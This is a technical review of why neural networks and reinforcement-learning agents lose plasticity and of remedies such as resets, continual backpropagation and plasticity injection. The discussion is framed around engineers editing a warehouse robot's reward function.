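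The optimiser can make this much worse. Adam, a very common one, divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. Once a network has memorised its labels, its gradients are tiny. When the labels change, the gradients jump, and with Adam's usual settings the average of gradients catches up much faster than the average of squares. If the gradient jumps from almost zero to a constant size, the first step is about 3 times as large as it would be under steady gradients, and the twelfth is about 6.6 times as large. In an MNIST experiment by Lyle and colleagues in 2023, Adam with default settings soon diverged and left most of the network's ReLUs saturated. Increasing a small constant in the denominator and making the average of squares adapt faster prevented this.

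Klein and colleagues report that dormant units tend to occur alongside stalled scores in DQN agents on Atari games. But in the 2023 experiments, networks often lost plasticity without any saturated units. A leaky ReLU lets through a fraction of each negative sum, so it can't get stuck at zero, yet networks of leaky ReLUs also got worse at learning when Lyle and colleagues kept re-randomising the labels.

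A dead unit can sometimes recover. Layer normalisation is a common extra step that rescales all the sums in a layer together before the units apply their cut-off. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, proved that it lets a small gradient reach a dead unit. In a simplified version that only divides the sums by their joint length, two units with sums of 3 and −4 have a joint length of 5, so their outputs are 0.6 and 0. Moving the dead unit's sum to −3.9 leaves its own output at 0 but reduces the joint length, which raises the other output to about 0.61. The loss therefore depends on the dead unit's weights, and since Adam scales up small gradients, the unit may become active again. The proof applies only if at least one unit in the layer is active and the normalisation comes before the cut-off.

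### Weights that grow

Layer normalisation rescales its input, so doubling all the weights that feed it leaves the output unchanged. Only the direction of the weight vector w affects the output, but its length ‖w‖ affects how quickly that direction changes in training. If w is ten times longer, a small change of a given size turns it a tenth as far and affects the loss a tenth as much, so the gradient is a tenth as large. A plain gradient step is then a tenth as long, on a vector ten times longer, so the direction turns only a hundredth as far. In general, for a step size η, the effective step size is η/‖w‖². Adam's steps don't shrink with the gradient, so its effective step size is about η/‖w‖, and weights ten times larger learn ten times more slowly. Under layer normalisation, plain gradient steps also lengthen w, because the gradient is always at right angles to it.

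Lyle and colleagues trained small networks on random labels for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and drew new labels 500 times. The weights grew and later labels became harder to learn, with or without normalisation. The gradients of the network's output grew until they were unstable in the network without normalisation, but shrank in the normalised one. They then rescaled the normalised network's weights to their starting length after every relabelling. This didn't change the network's outputs, yet the network kept learning as well as a new one through hundreds of relabellings. This is unusually clear evidence of a cause, because the rescaling changed only how much each later update changed the weights' direction.

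In Atari games, however, holding the effective step size constant often made Rainbow worse, because the agent had been benefiting from the decline in step size. Lyle and colleagues closed the performance gap by scheduling a decline from 6.25 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶. Changing the final step size often changed when the agent improved during training, which suggests that some parts of a game can be learned only with small steps. So a mature value network may be slow to learn a new reward partly because it needed small steps to learn the old values accurately.

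If that is the trouble, making the steps larger again might help. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) call this re-warming in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, and tested it on grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new examples right. Their network had to add two numbers below 117 and give the remainder after division by 117. It trained on a fifth of all the pairs, and usually got those right within a thousand training steps while still failing on the rest. Raising the effective step size could trigger grokking at any point in training, and the step sizes that did so also changed the network's internal features faster. Re-warming also improved generalisation in reinforcement learning and in image classifiers trained on a growing dataset. The increase has to be temporary, because fine adjustments still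 need small steps.

These results concern a network that fits its new data but does badly on examples it was not trained on. With this problem, the robot would learn that certain fragile parcels now score −1, but not what fragile parcels have in common. The formula for the effective step size is also exact only if the network's output does not depend on the scale of its weights, which is only roughly true of many networks in use.

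Very small weights can also keep a unit from learning. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) recounts a proposal that a unit is "mutually frozen" when its incoming and outgoing weights are both close to zero. In the ReLU example, the gradient for the incoming weight w contains the outgoing weight v as a factor, and the gradient for v contains h, which is small when w and b are small. When all three are small, both gradients are small too, so training barely changes either weight.

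### Features that merge

The last layer of a value network can only use the features from earlier layers. If those layers turn a fragile parcel and a sturdy one into nearly the same list of features, it will be hard to train the last layer to give them different values. Researchers measure this problem with the effective rank of the features. They collect the features of many states in a matrix and compute its singular values, which measure how strongly the features vary in each independent direction. The effective rank is the number of singular values, counted from the largest down, needed to reach a chosen share of their sum. If the singular values are 10, 5, 3, 1 and 1, the first three make up 90% of the sum, so at that share the effective rank is 3.

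Several studies that Klein and colleagues review found that effective rank fell as value-learning agents got worse. But in a thorough study of agents trained on fixed datasets, the link depended on the learning rate and the activation function. Only a collapse to a very small rank reliably identified agents that had failed to fit their data.

A network's features can become lopsided even if its task never changes. Lyle and colleagues showed this in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss* by training networks to predict random numbers from MNIST images, with the same constant added to every number. They then gave the networks new numbers to learn, and those trained with a larger constant did worse. Further analysis suggested that the networks had stored the constant in a single direction of their features, which was much larger than all the others. Value networks are prone to this when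 an agent succeeds. For example, if an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step and the discount factor is 0.99, every state has a value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, while the differences between actions may be around 1. Bordne and Biedenkapp cite this finding in listing diverging value estimates as one possible cause of severe plasticity loss.

*Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Prakash, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory that connects rank to the speed of learning. It splits a network's error on a new task into independent components, each a pattern of error across the outputs. Each training step multiplies a component by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ measures how easily the weights can change the outputs in that pattern. With η = 0.01, a component with λ = 1 shrinks to a tenth of its size in about 230 steps. One with λ = 0.001 takes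 about 230,000, and after 1,000 steps it still has 99% of its original size. Prakash and colleagues proved that a network can succeed within a fixed number of steps only if little of its initial error lies in slow components. They call it spectral collapse when too few fast components remain. A network that seems unable to learn a task may therefore only need more steps, unless λ is exactly zero for some of the error.

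The proof covers a much simpler network than any real agent uses, with one hidden layer of ReLUs, fixed output weights, and a frozen pattern of which units are on for which inputs. Under squared error, the values of λ in this model never change during training. So the theorem explains what a collapse would do, but the evidence that training causes one comes from experiments. In the series of ImageNet tasks described earlier, Prakash and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss, which is closely related to λ. An ordinary network still had many usable directions at the start of task 50 but only a few by task 300, and accuracy was higher on tasks that began with more of them. However, rewarding a network for keeping its features high-rank did not, on its own, prevent loss of plasticity in any of their four test environments.

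A network can even have features of high rank and learn nothing. In *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) constructed a network whose features have an effective rank of 98 on 100 inputs. The task is to output +1 for one input, −1 for another and 0 for the rest, and those first two are the only inputs that activate none of the network's hidden units. The output weights start at zero, so the only errors are on those two inputs, and the weights in both layers receive no gradient. The network therefore stays the same however long it trains. A sufficiently wide random network would, with high probability, learn nearly the whole task in one well-chosen step.

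Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the construction is artificial, but it shows that a measure which ignores the new targets can be badly wrong about them. They propose optimization readiness, a measure that combines the strength of the gradient on the actual new task with how reliable that gradient is across samples. If the loss is smooth enough, the measure guarantees a minimum improvement from a single step. On two supervised benchmarks, it was more reliable than measures that ignored the labels at ranking saved networks by how well they would learn, even with 1% of the validation data. Its drawback is that engineers need to know the new targets, but when they change a reward, they know the new reward function.

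### Steep directions and flat ones

In 2023, Lyle and colleagues tested whether training itself increases the curvature that makes updates overshoot. They started two copies of a network from the same weights, then trained one on changing targets and moved the other in random steps of the same length. They then measured the curvature each copy would face if it had to change its predictions in random directions. The largest curvature rose in both copies, but much faster in the trained one. Only the trained copy began to show interference, where reducing the error on one input increases it on another. Drift away from well-chosen starting weights therefore did not fully explain the problem.

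The older the network, the more slowly and less smoothly its loss fell on the probe tasks. In these networks, at least, the failure looked like slow learning. If they had been stuck in poor solutions, their loss would have fallen for a while and then levelled off too high.

Spectral collapse, the loss of curvature in most directions, can happen alongside an increase in the highest curvature, because the loss surface can become sharply curved in a few directions and nearly flat in the rest. If the highest curvature is 100, plain gradient descent is stable only with a step size below 0.02. Even at that limit, each step in a direction with curvature 0.01 covers only 1/5,000 of the remaining distance to the minimum, so covering 90% of the distance takes about 11,500 steps.

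Klein and colleagues describe an experiment on Atari agents that provides evidence against sharpness as the sole cause of plasticity loss. An optimiser designed to find flatter regions greatly reduced the largest curvature, but agents with periodic resets scored higher despite much greater curvature.

In PPO, sharp curvature and low rank can both arise because the policy has too little randomness. In addition to the earlier results on gradients and sharpness, Grieco and colleagues proved that as the standard deviation σ of the policy's actions goes to zero, the effective rank of the curvature falls to at most the number of action dimensions times the batch size. For the ant's eight joints and a batch of 64, the limit is 512 directions, in a policy network with tens of thousands of weights. The theorems assume that the policy draws its actions from a bell curve with the same σ in every action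 dimension. They also require certain averages to exist and stay within bounds, and the preferred action must still respond to the weights as σ shrinks. Under those conditions, a PPO agent can show both signs because its behaviour has become too regular, so it makes sense to check σ before concluding that the network has lost its ability to learn.

### Churn

An update meant for one input also changes the network's outputs for others. Researchers call the unintended changes "churn." For a small gradient step, the size of the change at another input depends on the dot product of the gradients of the network's outputs at the two inputs. Suppose a robot's network has gradients for dropping a parcel and picking one up whose dot product is 0.9 times the squared length of the gradient for dropping. Then an update that lowers the value of dropping by 0.2 also lowers the value of picking up by 0.18,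 and the robot may start avoiding parcels altogether.

A network needs some carry-over to generalise, but carry-over does harm when it no longer depends on how similar the inputs are. In the 2024 paper on separate causes, Lyle and colleagues computed the dot products for batches of 64 inputs in three networks that had lost plasticity. One had trained on targets with a large constant. The other two had trained on shuffled labels, one with ordinary ReLUs and one with leaky ReLUs. All three showed more interference than a new network, and their patterns of carry-over had become simpler in similar ways despite their different histories.

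These measurements show that churn occurs alongside lost plasticity, but they don't show that it causes the loss. Prakash and colleagues cite 2025 work by Tang and others that connects loss of rank to variable outputs, but argue that learning fails once the fast components are gone, even if the outputs stay stable. If they are right, a network can lose plasticity without churn. Churn could still contribute to the loss of plasticity in a value network, because the network's targets contain its own estimates. An accidental change in V(s′) causes an error in the target for s, and later updates train the network to match that target.

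### New experience in a full buffer

In *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) propose two mechanisms by which agents that learn from stored experience could lose plasticity. The first is a loss of rank like the one in spectral collapse. A large network with random weights has full rank almost surely, but an agent starts each round of learning with the weights from the previous round, so it loses that guarantee. This shows that rank can collapse but doesn't prove that it will.

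The second mechanism comes from the size of the buffer. After k episodes, the latest one makes up 1/k of the stored data. If the network has already found the best fit to the earlier data, those data give no gradient, and the gradient from the new episode is multiplied by 1/k. By episode 10,000, that gradient is a ten-thousandth of what it would be if the network trained on the new episode alone. Wu and colleagues' method, Sample Weight Decay, compensates by sampling recent experience more often.

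The theorem assumes that the buffer keeps everything and weights it equally, and that every round of learning ends at the exact best fit. The full equation has a second term for changes in the targets. To get the 1/k result, Wu and colleagues remove that term by setting the next step's value to zero, as at the end of an episode.

Wu and colleagues don't discuss edits to the reward function, but their equation applies to such edits. If engineers recompute all the stored rewards, every affected target changes at once, and the resulting gradient is not divided by k. If they leave the old rewards in the buffer, the new reward enters training only through new episodes and is weighted by 1/k.

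### Testing for a single cause

With this many candidates, a side effect can easily look like a cause. Lyle and colleagues reasoned in 2023 that a real cause should have the same relationship to plasticity in every setting. They trained 128 DQN agents on small tasks built from MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. In the simplest task, the agent saw a picture, chose one of ten actions and received a reward of 1 if the action matched the picture's class. Other versions used random labels or made rewards rare. Every 5,000 steps, the researchers ran the probe described earlier with ten random functions.

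Lyle and colleagues compared the results with the size of the weights, the rank of the features, the rank of the weight matrices and the number of inactive units. Each correlated positively with plasticity in some tasks and negatively in others. Larger weights, for example, were associated with greater loss of plasticity on CIFAR-10 images but slightly less on MNIST. They concluded that none of the four could explain the loss. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) similarly found that shrinking updates, dormant units and the rank of the features each failed to explain the loss in at least some settings.

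The test can rule out a single universal cause, but it can also wrongly reject a cause that acts together with others. The group's 2024 paper gives the example of a network whose units have all saturated, so that no gradients pass through them and its weights stop growing. This network can end up with smaller weights than one that still learns. Weight size then no longer correlates with lost plasticity, even if weight growth does cause harm.

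Lyle and colleagues therefore stopped looking for a single cause. They treated dead and zombie units, weight growth and large targets as separate mechanisms, any of which can do damage even when the others are under control. They also reinterpreted the damage in the 2023 agents, attributing much of it to the size of the targets and less to the fact that the targets kept changing. As those agents learned to expect reward, their targets had mostly drifted upward by a constant, and a large constant does harm even when nothing changes over time.

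### What a reward change asks of the network

Editing the reward function changes the correct outputs for familiar inputs. In their 2023 paper, Lyle and colleagues wrote that loss of plasticity occurs most robustly when the relation between inputs and targets changes and the network has to overwrite its old predictions. They were describing how networks lose plasticity over many such changes, and did not test whether a trained agent can learn an edited reward. A natural inference is that a value network could already have lost plasticity by the time of the edit, and that the edit would then be an unusually large change of the same kind.

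Gradual change also helps when only the labels change. In 2024 Lyle and colleagues re-randomised between 1% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 labels at a time, making smaller changes more often so that the total amount of relabelling was equal. Changing 1% at a time did little harm, but at 10% the decline was already much faster. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* reports that blending one task into the next can reduce plasticity loss even when the real change is abrupt. If rewards behave like labels, engineers might do better to lower the score for a dropped parcel from +1 to −1 in many small steps, though more parcels would be broken in the meantime.

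Researchers disagree about whether new targets for old inputs are hard to learn. According to Klein and colleagues, Sokar and others found dormant units even in agents trained on a fixed dataset, which suggests that changing targets do more harm than changing inputs. Elsayed and Mahmood see changed targets as more closely related to catastrophic forgetting than to loss of plasticity, because in theory the network only has to update its output layer.

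How quickly the value network adapts to a new reward may depend on the edit. Reversing the sign of every reward, the easy case described earlier, leaves an initial error of twice the old value function. The network has already learned that pattern, so much of the error probably lies in fast components, in Prakash and colleagues' terms. If the edit only adds a penalty for fragile parcels, the error may lie in slow components or in features that the network has merged. None of these papers tested either edit. Engineers could test an edit before relying on it by recomputing the targets for stored experience under the new reward and measuring how fast a copy of the value network fits them.

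## Tests of resets, continual backpropagation and other remedies

If a copy of the value network fits the recomputed targets too slowly, engineers need a way to restore the original's ability to learn. Researchers have proposed more than a dozen remedies, most of which either put fresh random weights into the network or keep its weights close to where they started. They have mostly judged them by accuracy or game scores, which show whether a network can learn again. After engineers edit the reward, a remedy's effect on the agent's existing values also matters. Some remedies preserve those values and others erase them, though a replay buffer can bring erased values back.

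### Continual backpropagation

A new network learns well partly because its weights are small and random, but ordinary training randomizes the weights only at the start. Dohare and colleagues designed continual backpropagation to keep adding randomness during training. After each gradient update, the algorithm finds hidden units that contribute little and occasionally replaces one with a new unit.

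To find them, it keeps a running score for each unit, called its utility:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 · |h| · Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's current output, and Σ|w| is the sum of the absolute values of its outgoing weights. A unit with a typical output of 0.02 and outgoing weights that total 1.5 has a utility of about 0.03. One with a typical output of 1 and weights that total 0.6 has a utility of about 0.6, so the algorithm will replace the first unit before the second. A dead unit outputs zero, so its utility shrinks by 1% at each update and reaches a hundredth of its former level after about 460 updates.

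The new unit gets random incoming weights, and its outgoing weights start at zero. It therefore has no effect on the network's predictions at first, although removing the old unit may change them slightly. The new unit can still learn, because the gradient for an outgoing weight depends on the unit's output and the network's error. The outgoing weights change first, and once they are nonzero, the incoming weights can change too. But the new unit's utility also starts at zero, which would make it the first to be replaced. To prevent this, the algorithm exempts each unit until its age passes a set number of updates, called the maturity threshold.

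The replacement rate, ρ, controls how often the algorithm replaces units. At each update, the algorithm adds ρ times the number of mature units in a layer to that layer's counter. When the counter passes 1, the algorithm replaces the mature unit with the lowest utility and subtracts 1 from the counter. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the last hidden layer had 512 units, ρ was 0.00001 and the maturity threshold was 1,000 updates. The algorithm replaced no units in the first 1,000 updates because none was mature. After that, the counter grew by about 0.00512 per update, so the algorithm replaced one unit roughly every 200 updates, or every eight passes through the images of the first five classes. The whole run took about 1.05 million updates, enough for more than 5,000 replacements in that layer. This averages about ten per unit, though the algorithm may never replace the units that contribute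 most.

With this schedule, the network no longer fell behind one trained from scratch, and it had almost no dead units. In the ImageNet series, an ordinary network did no better than a linear one by the 2,000th task. Dohare and colleagues found that a network with continual backpropagation did better on the 5,000th task than on the first. The simulated ant lost little or no plasticity as the friction changed. When the friction stayed constant, it kept improving for all 50 million steps.

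In the ant experiment, continual backpropagation also needed L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights that pulls every weight slightly toward zero at each step. Without it, the results were highly sensitive to the settings, and the replacement rate still mattered when it was used. L2 regularisation alone prevented the ant's collapse only when it was so strong that the agent got stuck with a worse way of walking. For the ImageNet series, the experimenters chose the settings with the best average accuracy over all 5,000 tasks. Engineers with a single long-lived agent can't choose a replacement rate this way, because they can't rerun its whole life.

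Continual backpropagation would leave most of an agent's old values in place. In the robot's network, the units that give dropped parcels a high value have high utility, so the algorithm doesn't reset them, and gradient training has to change them after the reward is edited. The algorithm helps by supplying new units that can still learn.

Values for rare situations are less secure. If a unit responds only to fragile parcels and none arrives for 460 updates, its utility falls to a hundredth of what it was, and the algorithm may replace it. Similarly, a robot that had learned to keep a fire exit clear might lose that value during a long spell in a part of the warehouse with no exit, while still favouring dropped parcels. Dohare and colleagues acknowledge that the utility score is based only on current data and that their method does not address forgetting. They suggest that a longer-term measure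 of utility might help.

### Periodic resets

In 2022, Nikishin and colleagues proposed a blunter remedy for overfitting to early experience. At fixed intervals, they reset the last layers of an agent's networks to new random values, kept the replay buffer, and immediately resumed normal training. For soft actor-critic, whose networks were small, they reset every layer every 200,000 steps. For SPR, an Atari agent with a five-layer value network, they reset only the last layer, every 20,000 steps. For DrQ, which controls simulated robots from images, they reset the last three of seven layers.

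Resets improved all three agents. Nikishin and colleagues reported the average over the middle half of the runs, using the best settings they found with and without resets. Soft actor-critic's score rose from 501 to 656 and DrQ's from 569 to 762, on tasks with a maximum score of 1,000. SPR's rose from 0.380 to 0.478, where 1 is a human player's score. The 95% confidence intervals overlap for soft actor-critic but not for the other two. The gains were larger when agents made more updates per step of experience. At 32 updates per step, resets more than doubled soft actor-critic's score.

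Each reset can also cause a sudden drop in performance. In a running task with a simulated cheetah, the agent returned to its earlier level within a few thousand steps, but the resets brought no major benefit because it had no trouble to begin with. In harder tasks with a hopper and a humanoid, the agent recovered and then did better than before. Resets also corrected diverged value estimates that ordinary training had failed to fix after hundreds of thousands of steps.

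The agents recovered this quickly because they kept their replay buffers. When Nikishin and colleagues periodically emptied the buffer, performance was much worse. They suggest viewing the buffer as a kind of world model. After a reset, the agent has lost its learned behaviour but still has a record of how the world responds to its actions.

The reward function stayed the same throughout these experiments, so every stored reward was correct and it was good for the agent to return to its old values. If the reward had been changed, the same fast recovery could undo the benefit of the reset.

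### Old rewards in the replay buffer

Suppose the parcel robot has stored a million steps under the old reward, and the engineers edit the reward and reset all its networks. Suppose also that drops are equally common before and after the edit. Five thousand steps later, only about 0.5% of the stored drops have the new score of −1. If the network learns the average of the rewards it samples, it values a drop at about +0.99, because training on the buffer has restored the old value that the reset erased. The estimate will turn negative only after the robot has collected a million steps under the new reward. If the robot stored only its latest 100,000 steps, as DrQ did, the estimate would turn negative after 50,000.

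Some agents, including SPR, use prioritised replay, which samples an item more often if the network's error on it is large. Just after the edit, the new drops have the largest errors, so the value starts to fall sooner. But once the value is below zero, the agent samples the old drops more, because their errors are now larger. If the chance of sampling an item is proportional to its error and nothing corrects for the uneven sampling, a buffer in which 10% of the drops are new gives a value of +0.5, compared with +0.8 under uniform sampling. The value still turns negative only when half the stored drops are new.

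Sample Weight Decay, the method that Wu and colleagues devised to strengthen the gradient from new experience, would help more. It gives each stored item a weight that falls with its age:

weight = max(w_min, 1 − age/T)

The chance of sampling an item is its weight divided by the total weight of everything in the buffer. For the same robot, with T set to 500,000 steps and the minimum weight w_min set to 0.1, the new drops make up half of what the network samples after about 200,000 steps instead of a million. However, because of the minimum weight, old rewards can still be sampled unless the buffer discards them.

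Wu and colleagues tested Sample Weight Decay with three algorithms on Atari games and simulated robots, and report improvements of 13.7% to 30.1%. The largest came in a humanoid running task with five updates per step. When they instead gave older items more weight, the agent did worse than with uniform sampling. They designed the method to preserve plasticity and did not test it on a changed reward, so its effect on old rewards is an inference from the formula.

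Recomputing the stored rewards is a cleaner fix, but it works only if the buffer holds the data used to compute the new reward. If the new penalty depends on how hard a parcel hits the belt, and the robot never stored its force readings, the engineers cannot recompute the reward for old drops. They could delete those records, but the agent would lose experience it needs to recover quickly. PPO avoids the problem because it soon discards its experience, but it also has no large store to relearn from.

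Even with correct rewards, an old buffer mostly contains the old policy's actions. If the robot has hardly ever lowered a parcel gently, its network can learn from the buffer that dropping is bad, but the buffer contains little evidence that lowering is better. The robot would have to explore to learn this.

### Plasticity injection

Plasticity injection, the method that Nikishin and colleagues used in 2023 to tell lost plasticity from poor exploration, avoids the sudden change in behaviour that a reset causes. They freeze the last layers of the network, called the head, and add two identical copies of a new, randomly initialised head. Only one copy trains. The network's output becomes:

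old head (frozen) + new head (trained) − new head (frozen)

The two new heads cancel out at first, so the predictions don't change. Suppose the old head's output for a drop is +1 and each new head's output is 0.3. The total is 1 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 1. To bring it to −1, training has to move the trainable head's output from 0.3 to −1.7. The number of trainable weights stays the same, though the frozen heads take up memory and add to the training time. The earlier layers, which turn the screen image into features, continue to train.

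Nikishin and colleagues also applied plasticity injection to copies of the agent at 25, 50 and 100 million frames to estimate when it began to lose plasticity. In Phoenix, the results suggest that the agent had already lost plasticity by about 25 million frames. Across 57 Atari games, injection helped more with higher learning rates and more updates per step, and less with larger networks.

Engineers could use the same test when a reward change seems to have failed. They would copy the agent, apply plasticity injection to the copy, and train both on the new reward. If the copy's values change and the original's do not, the original network was probably the obstacle. If neither changes, the engineers should check for old rewards in the buffer and for actions that the agent never tries. The network could still be the obstacle, however, because both versions have the same early layers, which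 may have merged features that the new values depend on.

Injection keeps the old head's value estimates, and the new head learns a correction to them. This suits a narrow edit, such as a penalty for dropping fragile parcels, because the correction is close to zero everywhere else. Reversing every reward is harder, because the new head has to learn a correction twice the size of the old value function. In situations the agent doesn't encounter after the edit, its estimates may stay close to the old ones, whereas a full reset would leave them arbitrary until training corrected them. Nikishin and colleagues tested injection only on agents that kept playing the same game, so these consequences for a changed reward are untested.

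Keeping the old predictions is also a drawback when they are badly wrong. Nikishin and colleagues note that injection can be a poor choice for a network whose weights have diverged, because such a network may need a more drastic remedy.

### Gentler remedies

Several other methods work throughout training. Regenerative regularisation, the method in *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization*, penalises distance from the network's initial weights. L2 regularisation pulls the weights toward zero instead. Both methods act on every weight, regardless of which of the agent's values it supports. After a change to the reward, they would gradually erode old values that new data no longer supports. They would also work against the new values and against good old ones that the agent seldom uses.

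Shrink-and-perturb reduces all the weights by the same factor and adds a little random noise. In the version Juliani and Ash tested, each new weight is (1 − β) times the old weight plus β times a freshly drawn starting weight. They set β to 0.5, which halves every old weight, and applied the procedure only when the task changed. They also tried a "soft" version that runs after every update with β at one in a million. At that rate, shrinking alone would take almost 700,000 updates to halve a weight.

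Shrinking the weights reduces the size of an agent's values more than it changes their order. In a three-layer ReLU network with no bias terms, halving every weight divides every output by eight. A drop that was worth +1 is now worth +0.125, and an action that was worth +0.4 is worth +0.05, so the robot still prefers the drop. Training then has to lower the drop's value to −1 from +0.125 instead of from +1. The noise, which is large when β is 0.5, may change the order.

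Other remedies target inactive units. Sokar and others' ReDo checks for dormant units at fixed intervals and gives them new weights. Since a dormant unit contributes little to the network's output, this should leave most values intact. CReLU replaces each ReLU with a pair, one that passes on positive sums and one that passes on negative sums with the sign reversed. One of the pair is therefore active unless the sum is exactly zero. A sum of −2, for example, gives the outputs 0 and 2. Abbas and colleagues found that CReLU reduced the loss of plasticity in Rainbow as it rotated between Atari games, but did not stop new learning from interfering with old. Neither CReLU nor layer normalisation removes old values, and engineers would normally build either into a network before training starts.

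Churn reduction limits the side effects of each update. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) describes a cycle in which churn in an agent's values and churn in its policy compound and bias updates throughout learning. The paper's method reduced churn and improved performance across a range of environments and algorithms. Tang and others applied the idea to continual reinforcement learning in 2025. After an edit to the reward, less churn should help the robot keep its value for picking parcels up while its value for dropping them changes. But if the method also suppresses useful generalization, it could slow the spread of the new value to similar drops that the robot has not sampled yet.

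### Where remedies fail or conflict

Most of these methods came from image classification or from agents with replay buffers. Juliani and Ash tested them with PPO in the jewel mazes described earlier and compared the results with those of an agent that kept training without a remedy. They ran each experiment five times.

| Remedy | View scrambled | Mazes replaced | New mazes added |
|---|---|---|---|
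| Plasticity injection | Worse than no remedy | Worse than no remedy | Worse than no remedy |
| Reset of the final layer | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| CReLU | Failed | Worked | Worked |
| ReDo | Helped | Helped, but gained nothing from earlier mazes | Worse than no remedy |
| Layer normalisation | Worked in training, but worse than no remedy on unseen mazes | Worked in training, inconsistent on unseen mazes | Worked in training, inconsistent on unseen mazes |
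| L2, regenerative regularisation, shrink-and-perturb | Helped | Helped | Helped |

Soft shrink-and-perturb combined with layer normalisation did best overall. The results were similar in CoinRun, where CReLU, plasticity injection and resetting the final layer again failed to solve the problem fully. In Montezuma's Revenge, Juliani and Ash tested only soft shrink-and-perturb and regenerative regularisation, and both methods raised the agent's score.

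A full reset had beaten continued training in the scrambled and replaced mazes, so PPO had enough time to relearn from nothing. Resetting only the last layer did not solve the problem, which suggests that much of it lay in the earlier layers. The version of plasticity injection in these tests also replaced only the last layer, while the original Atari version replaced the last two of five. Juliani and Ash suspect a different cause, that PPO violates the methods' assumption about independent data.

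Plasticity injection came last in these mazes, but it had done best in the earlier Atari comparison. Nikishin and colleagues used a Double DQN agent, which has a replay buffer, and gave it one of several remedies partway through training. Injection improved the overall score by 20% compared with the others. Resets, shrink-and-perturb and a wider network made no significant difference.

Results for other remedies also conflict. In the shuffled MNIST series, shrink-and-perturb almost eliminated the loss of plasticity, but it was hardly better than L2 regularisation for the ant. Dohare and colleagues tried 15 combinations of settings for ReDo with L2 regularisation, but it still did worse for the ant than L2 regularisation alone. They call this comparison preliminary. They also found that normalising each unit's output with statistics gathered over time eventually made the MNIST network worse,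 while Juliani and Ash found that a different method, layer normalisation, helped PPO in training.

More recent work has not settled which remedy is best. In 2026, Wu and colleagues compared Sample Weight Decay with plasticity injection, shrink-and-perturb and ReGraMa, which resets units according to the size of their gradients. Sample Weight Decay outperformed the other three, and combining it with shrink-and-perturb worked better still. The comparison covered only one task, a running humanoid, and used a network that already had modern stabilising features.

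*Plasticine* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) allows a broader comparison, with more than 13 remedies and six measures of plasticity in one code base. Its tests use PPO and a DQN-style agent, and range from single Atari games to sequences of ten game levels, with two million steps per level. The paper reports learning curves for separate environments but no overall ranking. In one sequence, a simulated dog learns to stand, walk, run and trot, with a million steps for each. The dog's body stays the same while the rewarded movement changes, so this test is closer to an edited reward than the mazes or the rotating Atari games are.

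For now, the evidence favours resets or injection for agents with a replay buffer, and continual backpropagation or a steady pull toward the starting weights for PPO. A remedy that helps one algorithm can make another worse, so engineers would do well to try several on copies of the agent under the new reward.

### Resetting values and keeping the world-model

After changing the parcel robot's reward, the engineers would ideally erase its old values and keep its knowledge of how parcels fall. This looks easy if the agent stores the two in separate networks. The engineers could reset the value function and the policy, keep the world-model, and train the new value function on the new reward.

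They would have to reset both the value function and the policy. If they reset only the policy, the old value function would train the new policy to drop parcels. If they reset only the value function, the robot would keep dropping parcels until the new value function had learned enough to correct its policy. Nikishin and colleagues found that, for DrQ, resetting the value function (the critic) was slightly more important than resetting the policy (the actor). They think this is because only the critic's errors train the layers that process the images.

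The separation may be incomplete because a reset that keeps those image layers also keeps features that the network learned while predicting the old reward, and these may not suit the new one. The best layers to reset varied between agents. SPR did best when Nikishin and colleagues reset only its last layer. They suggest this is because much of what an agent learns about an Atari game is in its features. Soft actor-critic, which received simple measurements such as joint positions instead of images, could relearn everything.

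A learned world-model can also contain the old reward. MuZero's model, for example, predicts the reward for each move as well as what happens next. If engineers reset such an agent's value function but kept its reward predictor, planning with the model would train the new value function towards the old values, much as an uncorrected replay buffer would. They would need to replace the reward predictor too, or use the new reward code to calculate rewards for the model's predictions.

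None of the agents in these reset experiments planned with a learned world-model. The closest evidence about such agents is that the reset agents recovered quickly with the help of a replay buffer, which records real events but can't predict new ones. Their recovery suggests that an agent can relearn behaviour quickly if it keeps its knowledge of the world, but it doesn't show that the agent would learn different values as quickly.

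A reset also erases the values that the engineers wanted to keep. The new value function would have to relearn that the robot should avoid people and shelves, and the robot could behave dangerously until then. Nikishin and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the drop in performance after a reset. One is to blend the actions of the old and new agents for a while, but after a reward change this would let the old values keep influencing the robot. The other is to train the agent on stored data before it acts again, which is safer for the warehouse if the engineers first recompute the stored rewards.

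## Experiments in which only the reward changes

When engineers change only the reward, what an agent has learned about its surroundings stays true. How quickly its values change depends partly on how well it can use that knowledge. An agent with only a value function must relearn its values from new rewards. If an agent keeps a separate value estimate for each of several drives, engineers can reweight the drives, and its choices may change immediately. An agent that plans with a world-model can in principle work out new values before it acts again.

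Most studies of plasticity change the images or the maze as well as the reward, and even a new mode of an Atari game changes some of the rules. Experiments that change only the reward are therefore the most direct evidence on whether changing a trained agent's reward would change its values, though most of them use small tasks and agents that have had little training.

### Relearning values from experience

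Anand and Precup (2023), in *Prediction and Control in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents a series of tasks with the same layout but different rewards. In one experiment, an agent crossed a small grid to reach either of two goals, worth +1 and −1, and the rewards swapped every 50 episodes for 500 episodes. In a harder version, a deep network learned to navigate a two-room maze with goals worth +5 and 0, and the rewards swapped every 500 episodes. The agents received a signal at each swap. Anand and Precup ran each agent 30 times.

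Ordinary Q-learning, a standard model-free method, needed a lot of new experience after each swap because its value estimates for the two goals were now reversed. A second version, which reset its value estimates at every swap, also needed a lot of experience because it had to relearn the way to the goals. Resets had helped many of the agents described earlier, but those agents had trained long or hard enough to damage their networks. The maze networks had trained only briefly, so a reset probably restored little plasticity and erased a good deal of knowledge.

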